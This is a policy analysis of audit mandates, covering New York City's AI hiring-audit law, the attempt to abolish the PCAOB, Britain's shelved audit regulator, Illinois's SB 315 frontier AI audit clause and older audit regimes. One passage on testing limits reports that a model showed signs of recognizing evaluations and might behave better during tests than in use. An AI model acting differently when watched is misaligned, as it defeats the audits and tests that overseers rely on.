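New York City's Local Law 144 is one of the first laws to require audits of AI systems. An employer that uses certain software to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion must get an independent audit of the software every year, publish the results and notify candidates (DCI Consulting, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). The audit covers the software rather than a company, and checks for bias by comparing how the software treats people of different sexes, races and ethnicities.

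The city council passed the law in 2021. It covers software used to "substantially assist or replace" an employer's own judgment, a phrase that could include most tools that score applicants. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had to write rules for applying the law, and the final rules it adopted in 2023 were much narrower. They cover software only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses the score to overrule conclusions reached in other ways, including by people.

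Suppose an employer rates applicants by weighting a software score at 40 percent, an interview at 40 percent and experience at 20 percent. The score could easily decide who gets the job, but the employer needs no audit because the score doesn't weigh more than the interview. If the score counted for 41 percent and the interview for 39 percent, the employer would need one. The department had good reason to define "substantially assist", which is too vague for employers to know whether they are breaking the law. But its definition lets them avoid the audit by adjusting the weights slightly, or by saying that a person makes the final decision.

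The effect showed up quickly. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had student investigators check the websites of 391 employers, where they found 18 published audits and 13 of the required notices to candidates. This doesn't prove that the other employers broke the law, because some don't use such software and others may have decided theirs falls outside the definition. An outsider can't tell these employers from those ignoring the law. The researchers named this problem "null compliance", and it also makes the law hard for the city to enforce.

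In December 2025, the state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, whose office audits government bodies, published a review of the first two years of enforcement. The review called enforcement "ineffective" and criticized the handling of complaints and the accuracy of the department's compliance checks, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The comptroller's staff found 17 instances of possible non-compliance among 32 companies, while the department had found one among the same companies, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for employers.

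The department had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to the comptroller's newsletter, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted. Applicants often didn't know that software had screened them, so they had no reason to complain. Enforcement that relies on complaints will therefore miss the employers that disclose least. An employer may also reason that publishing an audit that shows bias could help someone sue, while the fine for a first violation is at most $500.

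For two years the audit requirement was in force and had little visible effect, although nobody had voted to weaken it. The department had many other laws to enforce and little experience with this kind of software, so it would be unfair to conclude that the city set out to sabotage its law. The department has promised improvements, and the comptroller's review may lead to stricter enforcement.

### The attempt to abolish the PCAOB

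The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit companies listed in the United States, writes their auditing standards and can punish them. Congress created it in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act but kept it out of the ordinary federal budget, so listed companies and brokers pay for it through a fee.

In April 2025, the House Financial Services Committee approved a plan by Representative Bill Huizenga to close the PCAOB and give its work to the SEC within a year. According to TXCPA's *Saved by the Byrd Rule* (2025), Republican leaders then put the plan in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's main tax and spending bill. The House passed the bill on May 22 by 215 to 214. Because the bill dealt with much bigger issues, the vote is almost no evidence of what members thought of audit regulation.

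Merging the PCAOB into the SEC, which already oversees it, might have reduced duplication. But the SEC would have had to rebuild a large inspection program quickly. The PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, argued that its work couldn't simply be "cut and pasted" into the SEC, according to Accounting Today's *Senate Parliamentarian rejects PCAOB provision in tax bill*. Former board members urged the Senate to drop the plan, and many foreign audit regulators asked lawmakers to reconsider it, according to The Trusted Professional.

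A Senate procedural rule stopped the plan to eliminate the PCAOB. Most bills need 60 votes in the 100-seat Senate to get past a filibuster, but a budget bill can pass with a simple majority under a process called reconciliation. The Byrd rule keeps lawmakers from using reconciliation for policies that have little to do with the budget. On June 19, the Senate's parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official who interprets its rules, decided that the PCAOB plan broke the Byrd rule. The plan would therefore have needed 60 votes, and Republicans held 53 seats. Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Elimination Plan Flies Into Byrd Rule Wall in Senate* (2025) calls the 60-vote requirement "almost certainly" unworkable. The plan was dropped from the bill.

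The PCAOB is still operating at the end of 2026, but the ruling did not protect it from the SEC, which appoints its members and approves its budget. Williams left in July 2025, a month after the ruling, at the request of the SEC's new chairman, and the SEC has since appointed a new PCAOB chairman. An SEC that wanted lighter supervision of auditors could achieve much of that through appointments and budgets, without going to Congress.

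### Britain's planned audit regulator

In Britain, the construction company Carillion collapsed in 2018, not long after its auditor approved its accounts. A government review led by John Kingman recommended replacing the regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), "as soon as possible" with one that had clear legal powers. Linklaters' *ARGA delayed again* says the review raised concerns about the FRC's funding and gaps in its powers.

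The Conservative government shelved the plan for the new regulator, the Audit, Reporting and Governance Authority, in November 2023 to focus on growth and competitiveness. Labour revived it after winning the 2024 election, then dropped it in January 2026 to "avoid significant new costs to firms", according to City AM's *Labour scraps Audit Reform Bill to 'avoid' costs on firms*. The minister responsible, Blair McDougall, also wrote in a letter that Parliament was short of time, that audits and their regulation had already improved, and that the government had other priorities, according to *Government reneges on audit reform* in ACCA's AB magazine.

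The claim about improvement deserves some weight, because a new regulator would have been less urgent than in 2018 if the FRC had used its existing powers to fix the worst problems. But the bill would also have brought large private companies under the stricter rules for businesses of public importance, and even a better-run FRC can't do that by itself.

Some business leaders opposed the decision, even though it was supposed to save businesses money. The heads of the Institute of Directors and the Chartered Institute of Internal Auditors were among those who signed an open letter calling it "a significant step backwards". City AM's *IoD boss joins criticism of Peter Kyle's U-turn on Audit reform* notes that the government had "buried" the announcement in a detailed press release. Internal auditors had some professional interest in the reform, so the Institute of Directors' support for it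 is more telling. Directors of listed and other large companies would have faced more scrutiny, though most directors run businesses too small for the bill to affect.

ICAEW's *Government abandons audit reform bill* reports that McDougall still promised to put the FRC on a proper legal footing when Parliament has time. The FRC welcomed the promise and said it would help with gaps in its powers to get information, according to Board Agenda's *Government kills off audit reform bill* (2026). British companies still need audits, but the country lost the stronger check on auditors that the bill would have provided.

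### Which legal forms were easiest to undo

Requirements were weakest when they could not work until an agency acted. BSEE undid the requirement for government-approved verifiers by not approving any, and New York City's department made the hiring law nearly irrelevant by looking for few violations. Neither agency had to make a public decision, and what they did would be hard to challenge in court. Britain's regulator was similarly vulnerable because two governments could drop it without repealing anything.

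An agency's rule is harder to undo. The EPA took almost three years to repeal the 2017 audits, and the court would not let it suspend them in the meantime. But the law that the EPA relied on allows outside audits without requiring them, and the agency argued in 2019 that it was therefore free to repeal the rule. The 2017 and 2024 rules were also easier to undo because they came late in a president's term and gave companies years to prepare, so a new administration could intervene before the first audit was due. Starting the audits earlier would have given companies less time to find auditors, but it would also have produced some evidence and some audit firms with an interest in keeping the work.

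The PCAOB's opponents had the hardest task, because a statute sets out its existence, powers and funding. Congress can't cut off its money through the yearly budget because it is funded by a fee, and abolishing it takes a law that can pass the Senate. But this is only one case, and it depended on a Senate rule that most state legislatures lack. Congress can also weaken its own statutes when enough members agree, as it did with the exemptions from section 404(b), and it could override a state's AI law in the same way.

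A statute also protects only what it spells out. In Local Law 144, the council left the most important phrase for the department to define. The Illinois law's reference to "best practices" leaves a similar opening. New York's proposed S. 10373 would require AI developers to use state-accredited verifiers from 2029, but the state might not accredit any, which is the problem BSEE had. Legislators could add a fallback, such as letting developers use any verifier that meets the bill's independence rules until the state has accredited enough.

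## How the audit requirement survived in Illinois

Illinois legislators first saw the text of SB 315, the state's frontier AI bill, in May 2026, and both chambers passed it within 16 days. Trade groups representing much of the technology industry criticized its audit clause. Legislators kept the clause but loosened some parts and tightened others.

### From filing to signature

On May 11, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, a Democrat, put the new text into SB 315, a bill that had been waiting in the Senate since early 2025. SB 315 had already passed several procedural stages, so the new text didn't have to repeat them, according to the history in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, an earlier bill by Representative Daniel Didech, also provided for third-party audits of large frontier developers.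 Didech became SB 315's sponsor in the House.

Edly-Allen presented the bill on May 13 to a Senate committee, which approved it 13–0. Her first version gave almost no detail about who could be an auditor. The Senate Republican leader, John Curran, said he saw nothing in it that would "prohibit my next-door neighbor from being a third-party auditor", as Schweikert (2026) reported in *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*. Six days later, Edly-Allen filed an amendment that set out the auditor's qualifications, and she filed two more over the next two days.

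The Senate passed the bill 52 to 5 on May 21, with only Republicans opposed. The House passed it 110 to 0 on May 27, and Curran and the leaders of both parties in the House became sponsors that day. Edly-Allen had used Curran's complaint to improve the audit clause instead of dropping the audit.

The bill's opponents then turned to Governor JB Pritzker. On June 2, Amy Bos of NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, asked him to veto the bill. She suggested that if he liked the rest of the bill, he could use an amendatory veto to remove only the audit clause. An amendatory veto lets an Illinois governor send a bill back with specific changes for legislators to accept or reject. Pritzker signed the bill unchanged on July 6.

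### What the clause requires

The table compares the first text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), with the law. Most of the changes to the audit clause came in the second amendment, which Edly-Allen filed on May 19.

| | First text, May 11 | Law | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is covered** | Developers with a model above 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million | The same | None |
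| **Start of audits** | 2027 | 2028 | Weaker |
| **Auditor's competence** | Not specified | "Demonstrated competence", including experience with experts in frontier AI safety | Stronger |
| **Auditor's independence** | The word "independent" | No financial interest in each other, and no pay that depends on the result | Stronger |
| **Access** | Unredacted materials "as necessary" | All materials "reasonably necessary", but the developer can restrict copying and note-taking | Mixed |
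| **Main finding** | Any identified noncompliance | Whether the developer "substantially complied", with any material deviations | Weaker |
| **Details about the audit** | Lead auditor's signature | Signature, methods, information reviewed, staff and conflicts of interest | Stronger |
| **Public version** | Redacted report | Redacted report and a summary, within 30 days | Stronger |
| **State's version** | On request, with only the redactions that federal law requires | The developer can also redact trade secrets and security information | Weaker |
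| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | The same | None |

The audit covers compliance with one section of the law, which includes the safety framework, the transparency reports on new models, and summaries of the risks from models a developer uses internally. Whistleblower protections and the deadlines for reporting serious incidents are in other sections, so an auditor doesn't have to check whether a developer reported an incident on time. The framework must still explain how the developer identifies and responds to incidents.

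The same section bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an audit could extend beyond the framework. To check compliance with the ban, the auditor would have to compare the developer's public statements about a model's dangers with the results of the developer's own tests.

The words "substantially" and "material" give the auditor some discretion. Suppose a developer breaks two of the 40 commitments in its framework by publishing an update a week late and releasing a model before finishing a test of whether the model can help with biological weapons. The first text would have required the auditor to report both if it found them. Under the law, a sensible auditor would report only the unfinished test, and a lenient one might decide that the test was nearly complete and that this deviation wasn't material either.

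Developers must "annually retain" an auditor from January 1, 2028, but the law sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so the first public reports may not appear until late 2028 or 2029. Illinois's requirement to have a framework also begins on that date. But California already requires developers to publish and follow frameworks, so the first auditors should have records to examine.

The change to what the state can read probably weakened the audit requirement most. The first version would have let the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency read nearly everything the auditor wrote, but the law lets them see only what the public sees. The developer must describe and justify each redaction as far as it safely can, and keep the full report for as long as it offers the model, plus five years. The attorney general could presumably demand the full report in a lawsuit, but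 might need to read it first to know that there was a reason to sue.

A developer can be fined for skipping the audit or breaking its own framework, but not for a bad audit finding by itself. The maximum fine for a first violation is about the same as Brundage and colleagues' estimate of the cost of an audit with proper access to staff and records, so a developer that cared only about money would have little reason to choose the audit in the first year. The $3 million maximum for later violations and the damage to its reputation give it more reason to get audited.

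Large developers must also pay fees to cover the emergency management agency's costs of administering the law. Like the fee that funds the PCAOB, these fees make the agency less dependent on the state budget. But only the attorney general can bring penalty cases for missed audits.

### What the sponsors conceded

Lawmakers made three of their main concessions in May. They delayed the audits by a year, gave developers more protection for trade secrets, and stated that the law doesn't let private citizens sue. The last change probably had little effect, because the first version already let only the attorney general seek penalties. The laws in California and New York work the same way, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

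The bill had two larger limits from the day it became public. Only the attorney general could enforce it, and the audit would check compliance rather than whether the framework was good enough. The sponsors may have settled these terms with others before publishing the bill. Jeremy Kudon, head of the American Innovators Network, complained in committee that the audit broke a principle "that we set out at the very beginning", under which three states would follow the same framework. His remark suggests that legislators and industry groups had discussed the bill's outline in advance.

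Supporters of the law acknowledged the limits of a compliance audit. Scott Wisor, policy director of Secure AI, which helped shape the bill, called it "a huge step forward". But WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026) reports that he next wants outsiders to evaluate the risks directly, including whether a model is ready for release. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told Schweikert that modest standards like these could lead to stronger ones or become the long-term norm.

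The May 19 amendment also created a possible way to avoid the Illinois audit. The first text let a developer follow an equivalent federal law or guidance document instead of the state's incident-reporting rules, but still required an audit. The final law lets a federal document replace all of the Illinois requirements, including the audit, but only if that document requires independent audits that are at least substantially equivalent.

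### The objections and how well they hold up

Opponents mostly argued that nobody could yet do the audits. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology and communications firms, wrote that there was "no credible or standardized ecosystem" of auditors. Its letter to Pritzker, *SB 315- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Veto Request)* (2026), noted that nobody certifies, licenses or supervises people who audit AI developers' compliance. The Consumer Technology Association (2026) warned that companies could break the law only because they couldn't find a qualified firm. The Chamber of Progress also called the requirement premature, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

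The claim about certificates is accurate, but the law requires competence, not a certificate. Didech said lawmakers had looked into whether companies could do the work and found a "developing robust ecosystem" of small specialist firms, as well as large international accounting firms, according to Rewind 93.5. He had an interest in reaching that conclusion, but legislators at least investigated the objection before voting.

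Licensing auditors also has risks. In Gujarat, every auditor held a state certificate, but many still reported false readings. American offshore drilling rules relied on verifiers that the regulator had to approve, and it never approved any. The Illinois clause can work without an agency first approving a list of auditors, so it is harder for an agency to block it by doing nothing.

NetChoice made a more careful version of the objection in *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Bos, 2026), telling a House committee that the main problem was the bill's lack of a process for developing methods or certifying auditors, rather than the market's need for time. This gap is real, because the law refers to "generally accepted auditing standards", but nobody has written such standards specifically for frontier AI safety, and the law doesn't assign anyone to write them.

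Her claim that the bill had no standards for what an audit should assess goes too far. The law specifies which section the auditor must check and lists seven things the report must contain. Accountants also have general standards for checking whether an organization followed specified rules, which cover evidence, independence and the wording of conclusions. These standards don't cover how to judge whether a developer properly tested a model for dangerous knowledge of biology, so the audit team would need experts who can.

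Bos also criticized a ban on releasing models that pose "unreasonable catastrophic risk" and a definition of "child safety risk". Neither is in the law. She may have been thinking of another bill, since Didech's earlier one dealt with child protection. Her letter to Pritzker a week later repeated most of her testimony but left out these criticisms.

TechNet, an association of technology executives, objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. This would be a strong objection to an audit like the one in SB 1047, which would have required judging whether a developer's precautions were reasonable. But the Illinois auditor mostly compares a company's conduct with its own written commitments, and how subjective that is depends largely on how the developer words them. A commitment such as "We will test every new model for help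 with chemical weapons before release" is easy to check, but a developer can't really break one that NYU Stern quotes, which begins "we may also solicit external expert input".

The law may encourage vague commitments, because a developer that promises less is less likely to fall short. The clause that California legislators deleted would have required auditors to report any part of a developer's protocol that was too vague to check. Illinois has no such requirement, but an auditor could still mention the problem in its recommendations.

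Kudon objected that the audit would be an "expensive requirement" for start-ups with few or no lawyers. The law requires audits only of companies whose revenue exceeds $500 million a year, though some small companies could fall under other parts of the law if they adapted a large open model, one whose files anyone can download. Kudon replied that $500 million will be "actually not that much money" as the industry grows. The law doesn't adjust the threshold for inflation, so the audit requirement will gradually cover more companies, but they will still be able to afford an audit.

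NetChoice also warned that developers would leave Illinois for states with clearer rules. Moving wouldn't help them much, because the law applies to developers that offer their models in the state. Lawmakers estimate that Illinois, California and New York together make up about 40 percent of the American AI market, so avoiding all three would be very expensive.

Confidentiality is a more serious concern, since a leak of a model's weights or security arrangements could harm people as well as the developer. The May 19 amendment addressed this by letting developers keep documents on their premises and restrict copying. The later letters from NetChoice, CCIA and the Consumer Technology Association don't mention secrets, which suggests that this objection was largely settled. The amendment's protections would have been enough to control what auditors take away, but they don't explain why state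 officials, who already receive confidential reports under the same law, should get a redacted audit.

CCIA proposed studying the question first. It pointed to Virginia, which has told a state department to assess whether independent verification organizations could work. These are private bodies that a government would license or register to check AI systems. The department will look at existing standards, objective measures of risk and the cost of oversight. Such a study would be useful, but Illinois could do one before 2028 without making the audits depend on it. The Franken amendment originally proposed an assignment system for credit ratings, but it was turned into a study, and the United States never adopted the system.

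### Who could do the audits

By the end of 2026, two of the developers that the law is most likely to cover had let outside experts work inside their companies. In October, Anthropic gave six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, access much like an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto the METR team's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

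OpenAI followed in November with four outside organizations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) says that each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay before publication.

These arrangements weaken the claim that nobody is competent to examine a frontier developer. The audits would also need few people. If ten developers each needed a team of six for half a year, that would be equivalent to 30 people working full-time for a year. But few organizations do this work, and METR works inside both companies. If a few organizations check every developer, a developer that falls out with one of them will have few alternatives, and the auditors will need strict rules to avoid leaking one developer's secrets to another.

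The outside experts mostly study models and their risks, which the Illinois audit largely leaves out. The law instead requires the auditor to examine internal controls, such as whether senior staff responsible for safety have real authority, and to sign a conclusion about compliance. Accounting firms know how to do this but have less experience with AI safety. The law allows them to hire or contract with specialists, so mixed teams may do the first audits.

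For its first big report on Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR used internal data to estimate how quickly the company's models were improving. It concluded that they were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up, so readers couldn't check much of the reasoning. METR was still able to say that a risk report Anthropic had published in August understated the acceleration.

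Anthropic's reason for the redactions was plausible, and Illinois developers could give a similar one by calling the evidence a trade secret. The state's copy can also be redacted, so officials might have to rely on the auditor's judgment like everyone else. This makes the choice of auditor more important, and in Illinois the developer chooses and pays the auditor, as plants did under Gujarat's old system.

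Methods for testing models have their own limits. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, a report on the model's safety tests, describes more signs that the model recognized when it was being evaluated (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*, 2026). A model that recognizes a test may behave better during it than it would elsewhere. An auditor could therefore correctly report that a developer had run every test in its framework, even if the results said little about how the model would behave in use. NYU Stern notes that safety benchmarks remain contested and gives this as a reason to start with a compliance audit. The reason is fair, because an auditor can check whether a company kept a promise before experts agree on how to measure danger.

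### Why Illinois kept the clause

California is the most useful comparison, because its legislators added a similar clause to SB 53 in July 2025 and deleted it six weeks later.

| | California, SB 53 | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|
| **Who proposed the clause** | An Assembly committee | The bill's sponsor |
| **OpenAI and Anthropic** | Neither publicly backed the version with audits | Both backed the bill |
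| **Similar laws in other states** | None | California and New York |
| **Revenue threshold** | $100 million | $500 million |
| **First audits** | 2030 | 2028 |
| **Time for opponents to act** | Six weeks until the deletion | 16 days until passage |

Neither a distant start date nor narrow coverage can have been enough to save the audit clause in Illinois, because California's clause had both and was still removed. California's audits would have begun two years later than those in Illinois. Both clauses would also have covered few developers. California's revenue threshold was lower, but hardly any company with revenue between $100 million and $500 million was likely to be training models with more than 10^26 operations.

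The sponsors' commitment probably mattered more, because a committed sponsor can refuse to offer the clause as a concession. California's Scott Wiener accepted an audit clause that a committee had proposed, whereas Edly-Allen put one in her first text and Didech had already included audits in his own bill. When the clause came under attack, Didech said lawmakers were "comfortable keeping it in the bill". But a sponsor can't make others vote for the clause. In New York, Alex Bores had also written an audit requirement into his own bill, and legislators removed it before passage.

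The comparison better supports the idea that the companies' backing helped. OpenAI and Anthropic both testified for the Illinois bill, which showed legislators that two of the companies facing an audit were willing to accept one. Their testimony undercut the trade groups' claim that nobody could comply, and it created the kind of industry split that Culpepper thinks gives governments room to act.

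OpenAI's position had changed considerably since August 2025, when it asked Newsom to accept federal or European commitments in place of state rules. In April 2026, Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told an Illinois Senate committee that states could help create "a de facto national direction of travel". MultiState says the company calls this "reverse federalism". MultiState also credits a "sudden change of heart" by a key voice in the debate, a description that fits OpenAI.

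However, Niedermeyer was arguing for matching laws, and the audit requirement made the Illinois bill different. OpenAI's support for the bill shows only that the audit requirement wasn't enough to make the company oppose it, not that the company wanted the audit. Anthropic was among those whose concerns led to the late amendments, but reports of the negotiations don't say which changes it requested.

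The laws already in force probably also made it easier to keep the audits in Illinois. In California, Wiener had lost one bill to a veto, and dropping the audits may have improved the chances of getting any law at all. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) points out that most of the Illinois bill followed the laws in California and New York, and the largest developers already had to comply with California's. An Illinois law without audits would have added little for the public, so the sponsors had less reason to give them up. They also risked less by insisting on audits, since California's law would still have required those developers to publish their frameworks if the Illinois bill had failed.

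The template also limited what opponents could contest. In California, industry groups fought over definitions, penalties and whistleblower rules as well as audits, and legislators changed many of these at once. By 2026, most of those questions had standard answers. The audit was the one major new provision, which left it more open to attack but also meant that legislators debated it openly and had to decide whether its faults could be fixed. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes independent verification as a significant new requirement on top of existing frameworks, which is roughly how the sponsors presented it.

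The bill's speed may also have helped. MultiState writes that AI safety advocates had seemed ready to take a year off from big political fights before the bill appeared late in the session. The Consumer Technology Association's letter is dated the day after the Senate vote, and NetChoice's written testimony to the House is dated the day before the final vote. With more time, opponents might have organized a stronger campaign. But Pritzker had more than a month to consider their objections before he signed.

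Illinois also differed in its governor's stance. On the evening of the House vote, Pritzker said he looked forward to signing the bill, whereas Newsom and Hochul had both made legislators worry about a veto. None of the leading AI developers is based in Illinois, so Pritzker had less reason than Newsom to fear losing their investment. This explains the contrast with New York less well, because the developers aren't mainly based there either.

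A single success can't show which of these differences was necessary, because so many of them occurred together. It also can't show whether OpenAI and Anthropic made the bill easier to pass or supported it because they expected it to pass anyway. A better test would be an audit bill in another state that used a similar template but didn't have the companies' support. If the audit clause survived there, the template and the sponsors would look more important than the companies.

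### What could still weaken it before 2028

The legislature can amend the law during 2027, before anyone has to hire an auditor. Repeal seems unlikely after a unanimous House vote, but another delay would be easier to defend. NetChoice and CCIA have already argued that standards should come first. If developers and auditors do little to prepare, that argument will be as strong in late 2027 as it was in 2026. Similarly, small companies received repeated delays under Section 404(b), and then a permanent exemption.

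Congress could override the law. Skadden notes that Illinois acted despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws on AI developers. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that the three main federal bills on frontier AI would leave stronger state laws in place, but Congress had passed none of them by early December. Even without an override, a federal standard could replace the Illinois audit if the state's emergency management agency accepted it as "substantially equivalent." A generous reading of that phrase could allow a much less rigorous check.

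The clause could also be weakened without any change to its wording. The law doesn't define "best practices," so the first audits will strongly influence what the term means. If developers hire firms that offer only limited assurance, later auditors can cite those reports as normal practice. NYU Stern suggests that the emergency management agency publish guidance on what an adequate audit involves. The guidance wouldn't be binding, but an auditor who ignored it would have to explain why.

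Developers can meanwhile rewrite their frameworks. The law lists ten subjects that a framework must cover but sets no minimum standard for most of them, so a company could replace firm commitments with vague ones before its first audit. From January 2028 at the latest, it will have to publish any material change within 30 days and justify it. Changes made in 2027 deserve particular attention because they will determine what the first auditors can check.

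The computing threshold may matter too, because developers keep getting better results from the same computing power. A company whose models all stayed below 10^26 operations wouldn't need an audit, however capable they were. Only a new vote can change the number, although the emergency management agency can recommend changes in its yearly report, the first of which isn't due until January 2029.

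Only the attorney general can seek a penalty if a developer skips its audit or publishes an empty one. New York City's experience with hiring software shows how little a requirement can achieve when the responsible office rarely looks for violations. Missed audits should at least be easier to notice in Illinois, because the state will publish a list of the large developers that have filed the required disclosure statements, and anyone can check whether each of them has posted a report.

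Skadden suggests that developers consider a trial audit before 2028 to find problems early. Publishing the results would also give legislators some evidence about the cost and quality of audits before they respond to the next request for a delay.

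## Older audit mandates that lasted

Nobody has yet had to perform an audit under the Illinois law, so it can't show what makes an audit mandate last. Three older mandates offer more evidence. The United States has required audits of listed companies' accounts since the 1930s. The European Union and California run carbon markets that require outside checks on the emissions companies report, and the EU also requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms. The platform audits have produced only three rounds of reports, so they are much weaker evidence than the other two.

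### How private auditors got the work in 1933

After the stock-market crash of 1929, Congress passed the Securities Act of 1933, which required companies to provide audited accounts when they sold new securities. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 required audited annual reports from companies traded on stock exchanges and created the SEC.

The drafters gave little thought to audits at first. Early drafts called for an audit only if a company's filing looked doubtful, according to Fritz (2012). A later version had government employees do the audits. The Senate banking committee dropped that idea after hearing from Colonel Arthur Carter, according to Wiesen (1978) in *The Securities Acts and Independent Auditors*, a study published by the accountants' professional body.

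Carter was managing partner of a large accounting firm and president of the New York State Society of Certified Public Accountants, whose members stood to gain the work. He told the committee that private auditors already knew their clients' books and could do the audits faster and more cheaply than the government. When a senator suggested hiring five or six hundred accountants, Carter doubted that good ones would leave private practice and said Washington would need more buildings to house them. When Senator Barkley asked who audited the auditors, Carter replied, "Our conscience."

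The committee wasn't well prepared to argue with Carter. He had to tell it twice that 85 percent of companies on the New York Stock Exchange already had independent audits, and the chairman hurried him along after less than eight pages of testimony. Registration fees were supposed to pay for government auditors, but Wiesen thinks they would have covered only very limited audits. The senators barely discussed independence, although with government auditors, companies would no longer have paid the people who checked them. They left in place this conflict of interest, which the Gujarat experiment later measured.

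### Why companies came to depend on the audit

The 1933 act mostly made compulsory what companies were already doing. *Public Company Auditing Around the Securities Exchange Act* (Bourveau, Breuer and colleagues, 2021) studied the annual reports of 1,528 companies and found that the share with an auditor rose from less than 30 percent in 1900 to about 80 percent in 1933. From April 1932, the New York Stock Exchange asked companies applying for a listing to commit to yearly audits. Few large companies therefore had a reason to fight the requirement.

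The act then gave powerful people a personal reason to want a good audit. If a company's registration documents contained false statements, investors could sue its directors and the underwriters, the banks that sold the securities. Both groups could defend themselves by showing that they had relied on accounts certified by an auditor and had no reasonable grounds to doubt them.

In return, auditors took on the risk of being sued by investors under the 1933 act. Previously, generally only their clients could sue them for ordinary negligence. To defend themselves, auditors had to show that they had made a reasonable investigation. This liability partly offset the pressure to please the client, since a lenient report could now cost the auditor far more than the fee.

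Congress left the details of audits to the SEC, which had broad powers over companies' accounts but mostly let the accounting profession write the auditing standards. Robert Healy, one of the first SEC commissioners, recalled "the difficulty even of finding a definition for the word 'audit'". When the SEC investigated a fraud at the drug company McKesson & Robbins in 1939, the profession still didn't require auditors to inspect a client's inventory or ask its customers to confirm what they owed. The profession largely supervised itself until 2002, when the PCAOB took over from a board that accountants had set up in 1977, according to the SEC Historical Society.

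### Why carbon markets need outside checks

In an emissions trading system, the government limits total emissions and issues one allowance for each tonne. Companies must hand over enough allowances to cover what they emitted, and can buy any they lack or sell any they don't need. The EU's system started in 2005 and California's in 2013. Each year, companies in both systems must have an outside verifier check their emissions reports to reasonable assurance. The companies choose and pay the verifier.

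Suppose a cement plant emits 1,000,000 tonnes but reports 900,000. If an allowance costs €70, the plant saves €7 million, and 100,000 tonnes enter the atmosphere without allowances. Its rivals lose because they pay for all their emissions and the plant doesn't. Companies with spare allowances and governments that auction them also lose, because lower demand reduces the price. Companies that buy allowances gain a little from the lower price, so not everyone in the market benefits from catching the plant.

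Each loser also loses very little in a market of about a billion tonnes, so hardly anyone would investigate one plant for the money. Market participants' stake in accurate reporting is mainly collective, because an allowance is worth little if nobody believes the emissions figures. The EU's first verified figures came out in spring 2006 and showed that companies had received more allowances than they needed. The price fell by more than half within weeks. Governments had based the number of allowances partly on companies' own estimates, which outsiders had mostly not checked.

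The EU and California both control who can verify emissions reports. Each EU country has an accreditation body that tests verifiers' competence and impartiality, observes some of their work and can suspend them. California's Air Resources Board accredits firms and individuals, reviews conflicts of interest before the work starts, and makes companies change verifiers after six years. The EU can also stop a plant from transferring allowances until a verifier finds the plant's report satisfactory. This penalty takes effect without a lawsuit, unlike the fines in Illinois.

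The worst known fraud in the EU's emissions trading system was a tax fraud that didn't involve verifiers. Around 2009, traders bought allowances free of value-added tax, charged the tax when they resold them, and disappeared with the money. Europol estimated the loss at about €5 billion.

Verification has worked less well for offsets, which are credits for cutting emissions outside the system. Companies can use them in place of some allowances. The seller of an offset earns more if it exaggerates the reduction, and the buyer can use the credit either way. The EU accepted credits from a large United Nations offset program, whose governing body suspended several major verifiers between 2008 and 2010 over faults in their work. In California, Grayson Badgley and colleagues estimated in 2022 that nearly 30 percent of the forest credits they examined did not represent real climate benefits. They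 mainly blamed the state's formula for calculating the credits. A verifier could have applied the formula correctly and still approved a worthless credit, just as a developer can pass a compliance audit by following a weak safety framework.

Companies that want relief from the EU system have more to gain from changing the limit on emissions than from weakening verification. In July 2026, the European Commission proposed lowering the limit more slowly after 2030 and giving companies free allowances for longer, according to Xinhua's *EU proposes ETS reform to ease industry's decarbonization burden* (2026). But it was also extending verification to new companies through its carbon charge on imports, and a month later it published guidance on accrediting the verifiers (European Commission, 2026).

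### The audit clause in the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online platforms and search engines. Its strictest rules apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. *Explaining VLOP* (Rijo, 2026) points out that this size test involves no finding of wrongdoing. Services this large must assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as the spread of illegal content or harm to children. Under Article 37, they must also pay for an independent audit at least once a year.

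According to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026), the Commission added ChatGPT to the list as a search engine in August 2026. OpenAI will therefore need an audit of how ChatGPT complies with the DSA. That audit concerns a service offered to the public, so it won't cover everything OpenAI does to develop and secure its models.

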